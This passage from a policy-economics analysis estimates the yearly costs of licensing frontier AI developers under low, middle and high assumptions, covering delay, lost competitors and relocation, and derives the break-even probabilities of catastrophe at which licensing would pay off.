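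Losing competitors could raise licensing's efficacy if the remaining developers raced less. Users would still lose the products those competitors would have made, but the added safety would offset some of that loss. If efficacy rose from 10% to 12%, the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 5,300.

A licence can be worthwhile overall even if some of its parts are not. Suppose extending the wait from 30 to 90 days costs another $11 billion a year and raises the licence's efficacy from 10% to 10.1%. The extension is justified only if the yearly extinction risk is at least 1 in 400, even though the $101 billion licence as a whole is justified at a risk of just 1 in 4,400.

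### Low, middle and high costs

The cost of delay is based on the $67 billion growth in American users' yearly gains from generative AI. The low case assumes that every model arrives a month late and that better models caused half of that growth. The middle case assumes a three-month delay and attributes all of the growth to better models. The high case keeps the middle case's assumptions and also assumes that benefits to businesses and science make AI five times as valuable.

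In the low case, licensing excludes no developers, because computing costs already keep out any that it would exclude. The other cases assume that licensing removes one developer in six. Users then lose 4.5% of their $183 billion in yearly gains if the developers are close substitutes and 11% if they are not. The high case again multiplies the users' loss by five.

The low case assumes that relocation costs nothing. The middle case assumes that it costs $2 billion a year and that a tenth of development moves beyond the reach of licensing. The $2 billion is about what American satellite makers reportedly lost in yearly revenue after export rules tightened. The high case assumes $20 billion a year and a fifth of development, but both of those figures are guesses.

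| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Delay | $3 billion | $17 billion | $84 billion |
| Lost competitors | $0 | $8 billion | $101 billion |
| Relocation | $0 | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Full yearly cost | $4 billion | $28 billion | $206 billion |
| Efficacy | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Break-even probability if all Americans would die | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
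| Break-even probability for a $1 trillion disaster | 4% | 31% | Never worthwhile |

The totals may be somewhat too high, because the figures for delay and lost competitors overlap.

The break-even probability depends most on the size of the disaster. Reducing the loss from $4.4 quadrillion to $1 trillion multiplies it by about 4,400, while going from the low case to the high case multiplies it by about 64. For someone mainly worried about extinction, the efficacy of licensing matters more than any cost in the table, because it could be zero or negative.

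The table leaves out lives lost to delay, which could exceed all the other costs. If a three-month delay really did cause 7.5 million deaths worldwide, about 320,000 of the dead would be Americans, assuming deaths were proportional to population. At $13 million per life, that loss comes to $4.1 trillion, as much as the high case would cost over 20 years.
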